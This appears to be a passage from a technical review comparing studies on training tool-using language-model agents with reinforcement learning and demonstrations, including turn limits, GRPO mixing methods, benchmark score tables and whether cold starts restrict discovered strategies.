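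In both studies, a low turn limit eventually held the agent back, but a high limit failed in different ways. Xi and colleagues saw fast early progress and then collapse, while Shen and colleagues saw slow, noisy learning. The training methods may explain the difference, because imitating only successes never pushes down the probability of a failed attempt and so avoids the growing penalties that can destabilise methods such as GRPO. The tasks and models also differ, so this explanation remains a guess.

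Zhang and colleagues' best agent could make 50 calls from the start, which seems to contradict both studies. But it had already been trained on thousands of long solutions, whereas the agents in the other two studies had to discover useful long attempts by themselves. The *ASTER* method also raises its context limit later in training, from about 18,000 tokens to 32,000. Tool calls fell during its first stage and rose during the second, much as attempts in the web study first became shorter and then longer. Nobody has yet trained agents with and without long demonstrations under both fixed and rising limits.

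### Demonstrations during reinforcement learning

A trainer can also keep using demonstrations after reinforcement learning has begun. Hao and colleagues tried this to prevent the control-token collapse described earlier. They tested two methods that bring outside help into the reinforcement learning update itself:

- **Reference solutions:** one of the eight attempts in each group is a correct solution from the dataset.
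- **Hints:** the model produces two of the eight attempts with a hint in the prompt, and the trainer removes the hint before the update.

Two other methods alternate periods of reinforcement learning with separate supervised training:

- **Corrections:** the model imitates the correct solution to each task on which all its attempts failed.
- **Corrections with commentary:** the model also learns to write another model's comments on what went right or wrong in its attempts.

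The first two columns of scores show the average on BFCL-V3, the benchmark that supplied the training tasks. The other two show the Qwen2.5 model's scores on ACEBench, which has unfamiliar tools, first in the tool-call format used in training and then in a new one.

| Training | BFCL-V3, Qwen2.5-1.5B | BFCL-V3, Qwen3-1.7B | ACEBench, familiar format | ACEBench, new format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
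| Cold start only | 16.75 | 20.0 | 24.1 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 24.75 |
| Cold start, then reinforcement learning | 17.25 | 0 | 6.5 | 0 |
| Reference solutions in the update | 1.5 | 0 | 23.2 | 25.75 |
| Hints in the update | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 22.5 |
| Alternating, corrections | 20.0 | 23.25 | 21.6 | 8.75 |
| Alternating, corrections with commentary | 25.75 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 12.0 |

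On the training benchmark, alternating with plain corrections was the only method that beat the cold start alone on both models. Reinforcement learning after the cold start added half a point for Qwen2.5 but wiped out Qwen3's score, although the inconsistent use of Qwen3's reasoning block probably contributed to the loss. The commentary helped only one of the two models.

### Why mixing may have failed

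When a model rarely succeeds, adding a reference solution to its attempts guarantees a difference in reward. If the model's own seven attempts all fail, GRPO gives the reference solution an advantage of +2.65 and each failed attempt −0.38. Without the reference solution, all the advantages would be zero. The update therefore makes everything the model tried less likely, while clipping limits how fast the model can learn the reference solution, a constraint that supervised training does not have.

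These figures are calculated from the formula, and Hao and colleagues don't test this explanation. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the added solutions and the model's own output, which drifted much further from the reference model than in ordinary reinforcement learning. They also suggest that the learning rate played a part. Supervised training used ten times the learning rate of reinforcement learning, but solutions mixed into the reinforcement learning update had to use the lower rate. So alternating may have worked better partly because it let the model learn faster from the demonstrations.

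### Gains that depend on the format

Every trained Qwen2.5 model scored lower than the untrained one on ACEBench, in both formats. The cold start alone lowered the score by 7.5 points with familiar formatting and from 26 points to zero with the new template. Corrections with commentary, the best method on the training benchmark, lowered it by 5.8 and 14 points respectively. Hao and colleagues acknowledge the loss in their abstract, although they also list better generalisation among the benefits of alternating.

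The new template is a demanding test because the model can choose the right function and still fail by writing the call in its old format. Training on only 300 tasks in one format did little to teach it that the format could change. Training on demonstrations in several formats would test whether the performance loss comes from imitation in general or from imitating a single template.

### Do demonstrations restrict what a model discovers?

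In *SimpleTIR*, Xue and colleagues argue that a cold start can keep a model from finding new ways to reason. They used another language model to count three patterns in correct solutions by ReTool and by their own 32-billion-parameter model, which had no cold start.

| Pattern | ReTool | *SimpleTIR* |
|---|---|---|
| Building up the solution over several steps of code | 18.9% | 46.5% |
| Checking a result in more than one way | 82.4% | 86.0% |
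| Correcting errors | 25.8% | 38.0% |

*SimpleTIR*'s solutions contain an average of 1.7 of these patterns, compared with 1.3 for ReTool, but this doesn't show that the model had more strategies to choose from. A model that built up its answer step by step and corrected errors in every solution would score 100% on both patterns without varying its strategy. Comparing several attempts at the same problem would be a better test of variety.

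The two models also started from different versions of Qwen2.5, and ReTool's was specialised in mathematics, so the cold start isn't the only possible cause of the difference. ReTool scored higher on AIME 2024, 67.0% against 59.9%, and the two models scored almost the same on AIME 2025. Xue and colleagues accept that a cold start can considerably improve performance.

Zhang and colleagues' results complicate the argument by suggesting that the kind of demonstration matters more than whether there is one. The ReTool demonstrations in this comparison contained few calls and also led to low entropy in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The longer *ASTER* demonstrations led to higher entropy than direct training, but the agent's tool use still stayed close to what it had been shown, which is the kind of restriction that worries Xue and colleagues.

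The effect of demonstrations may depend largely on what the model can do before training. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 could already solve most AIME problems in text alone, so it could earn reward without learning to use Python. The Qwen2.5-7B base model in *SimpleTIR* scored only 3.2% on AIME 2024 in text alone, so it had much more to gain from the tool. It learned to use the tool without demonstrations once the trainer masked attempts that contained void turns. Testing whether demonstrations restrict the methods a model discovers would require training both kinds of model with and without them, then counting the different methods each finds for the same problem.
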